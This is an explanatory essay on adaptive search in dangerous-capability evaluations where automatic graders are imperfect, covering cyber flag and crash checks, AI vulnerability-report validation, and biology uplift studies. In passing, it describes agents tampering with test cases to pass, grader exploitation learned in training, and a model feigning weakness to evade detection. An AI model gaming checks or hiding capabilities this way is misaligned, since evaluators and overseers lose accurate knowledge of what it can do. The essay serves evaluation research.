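# Search objectives when success on dangerous AI tasks cannot be graded automatically

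## Adaptive search and the score that guides it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, helping someone make a biological weapon or changing people's beliefs on a large scale. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these evaluations, mostly on large language models. Many of the evaluations involve agents, which are language models connected to a program that lets them run commands, read the results and continue for many steps.

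Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 recorded agent runs on one such task, and each takes an expert four hours to review. Reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours, roughly twenty years of one person's working time, but the experts have only 200 hours, enough for 50 runs. So a computer has to score every run, and the experts review the highest-scoring ones. The evaluator will usually also use the score to decide which prompts, tools and agent programs to try next. If the score is systematically wrong, the search may fill the collection with runs that merely look like successes, and the experts may spend their 200 hours reviewing them.

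### Why evaluators search at all

A single fixed test set-up can miss much of what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a model that consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the model's release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already listed the general problem of unnoticed capabilities among the limits of evaluation.

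In AI evaluation, elicitation means trying to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods, which include prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, and taking the best of several answers. Another is to put the model inside an agent program, usually called a scaffold, which is the code that controls what the model sees, what it can do and when it stops. The institute cites research estimating that such methods improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

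*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows how much the agent program can matter when the model and tasks stay the same. The study ran five models with three agent programs on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst programs was 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and 14 points when they were counted as failures. The simplest program also had a somewhat different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference. This hardly matters to an evaluator looking for the worst case, because the search may change the tools too.

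Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the agent program, but the data contradicted this. No program was best in every case. A design with separate planning, acting and rating roles beat the simple loop on the harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. An evaluator therefore can't find the best program once and reuse it for every model.

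### The loop

An adaptive search repeats four steps.

1. Propose a configuration, meaning one complete set-up: model, prompt, tools, agent program and compute budget.
2. Run it on the task, once or several times.
3. Score the result.
4. Keep the configuration, change it or drop it, and use the scores so far to choose the next one.

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, searched over agent programs in this way, starting from seven handwritten ones. The search scored each program on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark, grouped programs with similar code, and kept the best of each group. A language model then rewrote one of the survivors or combined two. Each round added ten new programs, and the main runs lasted 20 rounds. In "red" mode the search rewarded unsafe answers as well as capability. Its most harmful program scored 81.6% on a scale where higher means less safe,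 against 76.8% for the least safe starting program. The error bars overlap, so the gain is uncertain.

A search can also hold the model and its tools fixed and vary the test questions. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) gave a second model, the profiler, a record of questions the target model had got right and wrong, along with the target's written reasoning. The profiler proposed a possible weakness and wrote new questions to test for it. The search kept the questions that the target got wrong and sorted them into types. It found, for instance, that OpenAI's o3-mini tends to hallucinate when a prompt repeats a false claim. Producing about 50 questions that the target got wrong took roughly a million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

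*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the feedback in step 4 adds anything over trying many things and picking the best. Its search proposes topics, writes questions on each, and looks for topics where even the best model makes many errors. On history questions, the best model's error rate was 10.3% on existing human-written tests, 25.7% when the search picked from topics proposed without feedback, and 44.0% when earlier scores guided the proposals. A run cost about $15. A question with a wrong answer key also looks difficult, so a search like this would reward such errors. Human checkers found wrong answers in about 7% of the history questions, which is too few to explain the gap.

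Step 4 is more error-prone when the scores are noisy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers asked Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, to improve their agent program after pilot runs. The model relied heavily on a single run and made broad changes that missed the main problems.

### Notation

Let x be a configuration. V(x) is true success: the share of runs of x that a full expert, laboratory, live-system or human-subject check would pass. For a single run, V is simply 1 or 0. S(x) is the proxy score, the cheap automatic score that stands in for V(x), and the grader is whatever produces it, whether a test program, a rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Write c_S for the cost of scoring one run and c_V for the cost of one real check. An evaluator who scores N runs and checks n of them spends

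N × c_S + n × c_V.

If a score costs 20 cents and a four-hour review costs $600, the opening case comes to $2,000 for the scores and $30,000 for the reviews. Reviewing everything would cost $6 million. (Running the agents costs money too, but that bill is the same whichever check follows.)

The evaluator wants to find x\*, the configuration with the highest V, but the search returns x̂, the one with the highest S. The loss is V(x\*) − V(x̂), which is zero whenever x̂ also has the highest V. S can therefore be on the wrong scale without causing any loss, provided it ranks the best configurations correctly.

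Choosing S is difficult. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, explains why three common scores each fail when used alone. A knowledge test overstates the risk if a model knows hazardous facts but refuses to share them. A refusal rate understates the risk if the model refuses most requests but gives usable help on the few it answers. A rating of how harmful the answers are covers only the requests the model chose to answer. The framework reports these measures separately because they have different units, so adding them would be meaningless. A search, however, has to rank configurations. Li and colleagues used a weighted sum of their criteria. Rosser and Foerster instead kept every program that no other program in its group beat on both benchmarks at once, which avoids adding scores but leaves more programs to examine.

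The score S(x) depends on the grader as well as on x. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites earlier work in which a benchmark score changed when researchers replaced the judge but kept the same answers.

### How a grader can be wrong

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs truly succeeded, and the grader passes or fails each run. These numbers are invented, but a low rate of true success is normal for hard tasks.

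| | True success | True failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the run | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Grader fails the run | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 runs that failed and passed anyway are false positives. The 10 real successes that the grader rejected are false negatives. Three rates follow:

- The false positive rate is the share of true failures that the grader passes: 495 / 9,900 = 5%.
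- Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the grader passes: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of passed runs that are true successes: 90 / 585, or about 15%.

At this success rate, a grader that is right on 90% of successes and 95% of failures produces passes of which about five in six are false. It is still useful, because fifty passes drawn at random for review would include seven or eight real successes on average, while fifty runs drawn from the whole set would include any at most half the time. When success is rare, precision is limited more by false positives than by missed successes. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 48%, whereas perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 17%.

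The harm from false negatives is harder to notice. Experts who read only passed runs never see the ten rejected successes, and the search moves away from the configurations that produced them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two error rates separately for a similar reason, which is that both kinds of error reach the model during training.

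All these rates describe one set of runs. A search that favours high scores changes that set and can reduce precision well below what the evaluator measured at the start.

### What makes success easy or hard to check

Checkability is how cheaply, quickly, repeatably and conclusively someone can establish true success. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives a related list of conditions under which he argues AI training works best: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei is interested in what developers can train. An evaluator of dangerous tasks must also consider what a check costs and what damage it might do.

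Cost and delay are the most obvious of these. A solved sudoku takes seconds to verify. Wei's contrasting example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. Brown and colleagues faced this delay with forecasts, whose true answers arrive months or years later, so they scored the model's consistency instead. In a consistent set of forecasts, the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both. Earlier research had found that consistency correlates with forecasting skill. But a forecaster who answered 50%, 50% and 25% to every such set of questions would be perfectly consistent without knowing anything, and a search for high consistency could well find that strategy.

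Repeatability means that the same check can run again under the same conditions. A test program can run a thousand times on a fresh copy of a machine. But a company whose network an agent has broken into will fix the vulnerability, and a person who has read one persuasive message will read the next one with changed views.

Conclusiveness is how strongly a pass shows that the work succeeds. When a small program passes a thorough set of software tests, there is little doubt that it works. An expert finding no mistake in a laboratory plan is weaker evidence, because the plan might still fail in the lab.

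The check may also do harm. Confirming that a method for making a weapon works could require making the weapon, and testing an attack on a live system means attacking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development as rare, expensive, and subject to legal and ethical limits.

Preparation can make some tasks easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. Li and colleagues similarly let the model that wrote the questions read Wikipedia articles or run mathematical software, and withheld both from the models under test. This works only when somebody can find the answer in advance.

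Wei's last property, ranking by degree, also matters to a search because the scores give step 4 of the loop no information if every configuration fails and every failure scores zero.

### Three processes that can exploit a grader

Grader exploitation means getting a high score through the grader's errors, without truly succeeding at the task. It can come from the evaluator's own search, the agent's behavior during its run, or the training that produced the model, and the remedy depends on the source.

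The evaluator's search can go wrong without bad intent from anyone. When Rosser and Foerster ran their method in "blue" mode, to find safe agent programs, one program scored 95.2% on the safety benchmark, where the starting programs had scored between 18% and 41%. They traced such scores to programs that refused to answer any question outside their field, which the search had kept because refusing scored well. The refusals showed up as a 43% lower score on a separate test of helpfulness. When helpfulness also counted in the final choice, the top program scored 49.2% for safety.

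An agent under test can exploit the grader within a single run, possibly without any search, if it can reach the grader or guess how it works. Brown and colleagues mention models that modified a test case instead of writing correct code.

Developers now train models against automatic checkers, and Cai and colleagues note that many training systems simplify the reward to a pass-or-fail result to reduce what they call verifier hacking. If the evaluator's grader resembles one used in training, the model may already have habits that earn high scores from it before the evaluation starts.

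Testing one fixed configuration removes the evaluator's search, and denying the agent access to the grader blocks direct tampering. Neither measure addresses habits learned in training. These processes can also compound one another. For example, a search over agent programs will favour those in which the agent tampers most often, because they get higher scores.

### Claiming that a capability exists, and claiming that it doesn't

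The claim "the system can do this" requires only one configuration x with a confirmed true success. A single real success among the experts' 50 runs establishes it, however bad the grader was and however many runs it took, but doesn't show how often the system succeeds. *CONTRA* (2026) used a model-assisted search over the configurations of personal agents and found harmful behaviour in 75.1% of 473 publicly available skills, which are add-ons for such agents. This is the share of skills for which the search found at least one harmful case, not the rate of harm an ordinary user would encounter, and the tools in the tests were simulated.

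The claim that a system cannot do a task covers every configuration, including those nobody tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Even the narrower claim that none of the 10,000 runs succeeded is hard to support. If experts review 50 runs chosen at random and all 50 are failures, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a success rate of about 5.8%, or some 580 successes among the 10,000. If they instead review the 50 runs the grader ranked highest, the result sets no such limit for the other runs.

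Mahran identifies a further problem that more searching would not solve. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can also imitate a model that draws fewer, and if the imitation is exact, the evaluator cannot detect it from the answers. A weaker model cannot pass as a stronger one, because it has to treat inputs alike when it cannot tell them apart, and the evaluator can catch that. The proof concerns an idealized model that can produce any pattern of answers. Real models may imitate weakness badly, and Mahran accepts that a sharper evaluator can catch the ones that do. He still concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to assume the model is cooperating.

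Developers still make decisions that depend on a dangerous capability being absent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of moving to in-depth tests, with fine-tuning and agent tools, if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The assessors gave the policy 50% for its treatment of elicitation. The policy named sensible methods but offered no evidence that the developer's effort would match what a real attacker might put in.

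## What can be checked automatically in cyber tasks

A successful cyberattack usually leaves a trace that another program can look for, such as a stolen password or a crashed server. Evaluators can therefore score many cyber tasks in seconds and at almost no cost, unlike most other dangerous tasks. Some researchers treat passing the automatic check as equivalent to true success. Whether they are right depends on the task and on what the evaluator wants to know.

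### Flags, crashes and access

Many cyber benchmarks use the format of capture-the-flag competitions. The organisers hide a string of text, called the flag, inside a practice target, and whoever submits the right string gets the points. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. An agent receives a description and perhaps some files, runs commands to find the flag, and submits its answer to a small program, which returns 1 if the answer matches the stored flag and 0 if it doesn't.

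An agent can't realistically guess a long, random flag. A flag with 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so an agent that made a million guesses would have about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of success. A correct flag therefore proves that the agent obtained the string, but not that it broke in to get it.

A crash check needs no planted secret. The agent submits an input, the evaluator feeds it to a clean copy of the target program, and a monitor records whether the program crashes. In a February 2026 Anthropic post, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues say they focused on memory errors because these are relatively easy to validate. Memory errors often crash the program, and tools called sanitizers catch others that don't. A logic error, such as a missing permission check, leaves the program running normally, so neither method detects it. A search that scores configurations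 by crashes will therefore drop those that are good at finding logic errors, however serious the errors are.

A reproduced crash proves that a particular input triggers a fault in a particular version of a program. It doesn't show that an attacker could get that input to the program in normal use, or would gain anything beyond stopping it. Tom's Hardware reported that in tests on more than 7,000 open-source projects, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found around 600 crashes but only 10 severe vulnerabilities.

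In an access check, a program tests whether the agent can do something reserved for authorised users, such as reading a protected file or running a command as administrator. A pass proves control of that machine as the evaluator set it up, and the set-up can remove much of the difficulty. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) describes a test on 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each flaw and became able to run code of its choosing in 181 of the 250 trials. But every trial started from a crash that someone had already found, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody has independently replicated it.

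### What a reliable check makes possible

Boyi Wei and colleagues argue that cyber tasks suit iterative improvement because attackers can tell when they have succeeded and have a financial reason to keep trying. (This is not the Wei who proposed the verifier's law.) Someone who decrypts a message can read it, and someone who breaks into a database can see the data. An attacker can therefore run an agent many times, keep what works, and continue paying for computing power as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost. Testing the agent only in its original form would then understate the risk.

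How much an attacker can do this depends on whether earlier attempts affect later ones. The paper calls a target non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or make identical copies of it, as with a program stored on the attacker's own computer. A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several failures, or a company may watch its network more closely after a failed intrusion.

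An attacker can fail hundreds of times on a resettable target and lose only the cost of computing. In the paper, the attacker gets a single attempt at a live system that cannot be reset, so all improvements have to be made beforehand. The distinction is less clear than it seems, because an attacker who learns enough about a live system may be able to build an imitation and practise on that.

The paper describes five ways to improve an agent without outside knowledge or a stronger model. Compute is given below in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of running one H100, a processor used for AI.

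| Change to the agent | Possible if the attacker can't reset the target? | Cost in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Start the task again after a failure | No | Up to 33 attempts for 8 GPU-hours |
| Allow more steps in each attempt | Yes | 2.5 GPU-hours, beyond which gains stopped |
| Rewrite the prompt after each failure | No | Up to 15 rewrites for 8 GPU-hours |
| Train the model on its own successful runs | Yes | 7.1 GPU-hours |
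| Rewrite the agent program's workflow | Yes | About 2 GPU-hours per revision |

The experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model that anyone can download and modify. Ten of InterCode CTF's 100 tasks were unsolvable. Wei and colleagues split the rest into 54 for developing the agent and 36 for testing it, with a similar mix of difficulty in each set.

They measured repeated attempts by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

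pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 75%. Counting the task as solved makes sense for an attacker who can recognise the one success. (With an imperfect check, extra attempts also collect false passes.)

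The unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of the 36 test tasks, or about 21, with one attempt. The best method was rewriting the prompt after each failure. With 8 GPU-hours, costing less than $36, it raised the success rate to above about 81%, or at least 29 tasks, a relative improvement of more than 40%. It also beat simply trying again. However, part of the improvement comes from repetition alone, because the comparison is between many attempts and a baseline of one. Gains were smaller where the attacker gets only one attempt.

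Training the model on just 33 successful runs improved its results on the test tasks. Training for longer on the same runs raised the success rate of single attempts on the development tasks, but it also made the model's solutions more alike, so the model solved fewer tasks when given many attempts. The best configuration for one attempt may therefore not be the best for thirty. The search over workflows was guided only by the average success rate on the development tasks, so performance swung widely between revisions despite a general upward trend. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until performance levels off, and that they show it has done so.

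The experiment shows that a small budget and a reliable check can raise a fixed model's success rate a lot, at least on easy tasks. But the model dates from 2024, so its success rates don't show what agents can do now. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The 40% gain also won't carry over directly, since an agent that already solves 90% of the tasks can't improve that much.

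### Are the checks perfect?

Wei and colleagues first say that strong checks are common in many areas of cybersecurity, and later make the stronger claim that cyber tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". A perfect verifier would have a false positive rate of zero and a sensitivity of 100%, and would test what the evaluator cares about.

The benchmark needed repairs before its scores meant much. Of the ten tasks the researchers removed, seven depended on competition servers that had stopped working, two required the agent to look at images, which the model couldn't do, and one lacked a file. An agent scores zero on such tasks whatever its skill, and an evaluator who hadn't noticed would have mistaken the zeros for weakness. Careful preparation can fix this, but it is harder to correct for what a flag doesn't measure.

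Checking whether an agent captured the flag doesn't measure stealth. An agent that sets off every alarm on its way to the flag gets the same score as one that nobody notices. The evaluator can run intrusion-detection software during the test and count the alerts, but the count covers only what that software detects, and real defenders use many different tools.

Practice targets also rarely have anyone defending them, so an agent that needs a whole day to recover a flag may still get full marks. Speed matters in a real intrusion because the defenders may throw the intruder out. Wei and colleagues cite figures from CrowdStrike, a security company, showing that criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to others on the network, a measure called "breakout time".

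A flag check doesn't test which systems the agent accessed. Professional testers work under an agreement that lists the systems they may enter. An agent that reached the flag through an unlisted machine would break the agreement and still pass the check. This is one of the easier gaps to close, because a program can compare the agent's network connections with a list of permitted addresses, provided the agent can't alter the logs.

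Evaluators also can't always tell whether the agent solved the task or looked up the answer. People publish solutions to old competition tasks, and a model may have read them in training or may find them online during the run. InterCode CTF stores each correct flag in the same file as the task description, so the evaluator has to keep that file out of the agent's reach. The instructions in one of the paper's sample tasks allowed the agent to install new software, which normally requires an internet connection. Generating a new random flag for every run prevents an agent from copying an old flag, but not from following a published solution step by step.

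The score also doesn't reflect severity, since a captured flag earns 1 whether the weakness behind it is trivial or would expose thousands of companies. This matters little on a practice task, because the designer chose the weakness and knows how severe it is. But someone has to judge the severity of a newly found vulnerability.

The claim that success can be checked perfectly is nearly true when the task is to recover a well-made flag. It may also be nearly true for a thief, who knows whether the money arrived. But evaluators usually want to know more than that, and real software has no planted flags.

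### When people check a model's findings

In 2026 Anthropic used its models to look for unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software and paid outside security firms to check the results. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 of those (94.2%) as valid.

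The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices, arrived at a very different number. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 reported vulnerabilities, and they accepted five, or 11%, according to lead developer Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs and said three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

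Most of this gap comes from what each side counted. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the firm confirms a real bug, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers decline to fix it because it falls outside the threats they defend against. By a similar standard, curl's figure would be 41 out of 45, or 91%. The 11% figure counts only the bugs that the maintainers consider vulnerabilities.

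The curl reports came with reproducers, which are files or programs that demonstrate the reported problem. An automatic check that ran them could have confirmed many of the faults, but it could not have distinguished the five vulnerabilities from the 36 ordinary bugs. The precision of the same reports would be 91% if any real fault counted as a success, but 11% if only vulnerabilities did. An evaluator who ranked configurations by the number of real faults they found might therefore favor those that report the largest number of trivial bugs.

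Curl isn't a typical project, because decades of scrutiny have probably removed most of its serious flaws. Stenberg also says that the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. But an earlier scan had similar results. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that a Mythos report in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and that after several hours of work the team was left with one, of low severity. Three of the others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. He was more positive about the report's roughly twenty ordinary bugs, which he said included barely any false positives.

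The 94.2% also applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed. Help Net Security made this point about the May figures, when reviewers had examined 1,900 of 23,019 findings and confirmed about 91% of those they examined. It relied on an analysis by Echo, a software supply-chain company, which argued that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. If reviewers saw the most promising findings first, the confirmation rate for the rest may be lower.

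Even counting distinct findings is difficult. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell in November because many findings already reported to maintainers turned out to be duplicates of one another. A search that earns a point for each reported vulnerability could earn several for the same bug.

### How well severity ratings hold up

Models have been less reliable at judging how severe a vulnerability is than at judging whether it exists. By May, according to Anthropic, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings with those ratings and projected nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities, which assumes that the unreviewed findings would be confirmed at the same rate. At the model's launch, Anthropic's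 expert reviewers had agreed exactly with its severity ratings in about 90% of a much smaller sample of 198 reports, according to Tom's Hardware.

In a smaller set of 27 findings with entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the model had rated eight critical, but only one of those ratings held up under independent scoring and the maintainers' own assessment. Help Net Security reports that 14 of the 27 ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. The maintainers scored one finding that the model had rated critical at 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Ratings can fail this way because source code often doesn't reveal such conditions, which depend on how people install and use the software.

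Human assessors also disagree about severity. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) cites a vulnerability that scored 8.1 out of 10 on Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting bugs, and 3.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database. It also notes that no benchmark records how far independent assessors differ on the same report. If a model matches the official rating half the time, it is therefore unclear how many of the mismatches are the model's errors. Stenberg writes that the curl team has given up on the standard scoring system and uses its own judgement to put each vulnerability into a broad category.

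People don't fully agree on whether code is vulnerable in the first place. *VulValidate* (2026) compared two studies in which people had labelled the same functions (small units of a program) as vulnerable or secure. It measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two assessors agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two human studies had a kappa of 0.55.

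An agent that tested the functions by running code reached the same kappa with one of the human studies, agreeing on 71 of 92 functions. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent confirmed a vulnerability where the people had called the function secure. In seven of these cases the people had located the reported flaw in a different function, and in the other ten they had concluded that the code change behind the label was not a security fix. An evaluator who treated the human labels as correct would count all 17 as false positives, although some may be real flaws that the people missed.

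Evaluators can reduce confusion by deciding before the search who will judge each question. On severity, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally defers to the maintainers, who know how people use their software.

### Why evaluators rarely test on live systems

An evaluator could settle some of these questions by attacking the real system, which has real defenders and real data. But evaluators can rarely do that even once, let alone the hundreds of times a search would need.

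Entering a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in many countries, and calling it research is not generally a defence. Permission from one company doesn't cover its suppliers, its customers or the cloud provider whose machines it rents. Agents make it harder to stay within the permission given, because the evaluator can't predict every system they will try to reach. Even an authorised attack may interrupt a service or expose personal data if it succeeds.

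A live test is also hard to repeat, because the owner will fix the vulnerability after a successful attack and may be more alert after a failed one. The evaluator then tests the next configuration against a different system, so the two scores can't be fairly compared.

Reporting a vulnerability to the software's maintainers is lawful and much safer, but it is slow. Anthropic said in May that severe bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. By November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the firms' verdicts, but a much slower one.

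The people who review security reports are already overstretched. Curl was receiving more than one report a day in May, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* describes spending almost all his days on them. A search that proposes ten configurations an hour can't wait for his answer, so evaluators usually score the agent on a private copy of the target, which has no defenders unless the evaluator pays for them.

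## What stands in for laboratory results in biological tasks

Cyber evaluators can attack a private copy of a network, but nobody can safely make a dangerous pathogen to test whether an AI system's advice works. Evaluators of biological tasks therefore score something harmless and assume that the score tracks the real outcome. The table lists the usual substitutes, starting with the one furthest from a laboratory result.

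| What the evaluator scores | Who or what scores it | Cost of a score | Assumption that links it to true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to multiple-choice questions | A program with an answer key | Almost nothing | Someone who has the right facts can do the work |
| Diagnoses of experiments that went wrong | A program with an answer key, or a language model if the answers are free text | Almost nothing, or a small computing charge | Someone in the laboratory would notice the problem and describe it well enough to get the same help |
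| Written laboratory instructions | An expert or a language model with a rubric | Expert time, or a small computing charge | Instructions that look complete would work, and the user could follow them |
| Predicted properties of a molecule | Scientific software | Computing time | The molecule behaves as predicted |
| Results of harmless laboratory tasks | Instruments and laboratory staff | Weeks of laboratory time | The skills carry over to the dangerous task |

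The order is only rough, because a computed prediction can be good evidence about how a molecule behaves but no evidence about whether a beginner could make it.

### Written tests

Multiple-choice tests are the cheapest to run. LAB-Bench, for example, consists of biology research questions with one accepted answer each, so a program can mark thousands of configurations for almost nothing. But the questions are public, and in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a few participants given LAB-Bench and another public test found questions posted online in full. A high score also shows only that the system can supply facts.

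Troubleshooting questions are closer to practice, because the answerer reads about an experiment and must work out what went wrong or what to do next. The best-known set, the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Zhang and colleagues report that experts scored 22%, novices with internet access 5%, and novices who also had language models 28%. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by Hindustan Times in May 2026, reports that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% working alone.

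The all-or-nothing marking makes the experts look weaker, and the models further ahead, than they would if each statement were marked separately. Suppose a question has five statements and the answerer judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of full marks is then q^5, so a score of 22% corresponds to getting about 74% of the statements right, and a score of 59% to about 90%. A search would rank configurations in the same order under either marking.

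The test measures practical knowledge. Developers sometimes use only some of its questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the 107 questions, out of 279, that need no images, and cautions against reading them as scores on the full test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives similar results for private questions with free-text answers. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set, while the best models scored up to about 61%, a relative gain of 60%. On biology troubleshooting, the experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%, a relative gain of almost 90%. Language models graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says checking the quality of such graders is still a significant part of its work.

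All these questions come with a description written by an expert. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and may not know which details to mention.

### Written protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A model can write one in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. The institute had a language-model judge score protocols from 1 to 10 on a feasibility rubric, where a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It then tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores. How much this supports the rubric depends on which protocols it chose, since testing only the high-scoring ones would reveal false positives but not false negatives. A beginner may also fail with a protocol that works for someone skilled.

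The institute also compared non-experts who used models with non-experts who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean the success rate was 4.7 times higher. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's success rate would be 34%. If 40% had succeeded, it would be 76%, which is less than double.

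Zhang and colleagues report as their main result that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of biology tasks, but this figure is also an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The written and multiple-choice part of the study had only ten participants, who alternated between working with and without models.

One long task in that study showed no benefit from using models. Participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed much of the need for help. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

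### A randomized trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attended 37 on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours.

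The five tasks used harmless materials but called for skills similar to those needed to produce a virus. They included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who measured the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The pass mark still depended partly on judgement. After the study, but before learning who had been in which group, the researchers lowered one threshold to a fifth of its original value to match what their own staff could achieve.

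The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group (P = 0.059).

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%.

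Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the final step of the DNA task. An evaluator would have reported a fairly consistent benefit when scoring the trial by steps completed, but no benefit when scoring it by finished work.

### Why the laboratory result was so much weaker

Chance partly explains why the trial's results differ from those of the written studies. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and can't rule out a useful amount of help. But it had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the written studies, which found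 odds more than four times higher.

Another possibility is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't convey. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, which fits this explanation. The results by task fit it less well. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. They did badly at planning the DNA task, which is largely reading sequences and choosing materials and can be done at a desk.

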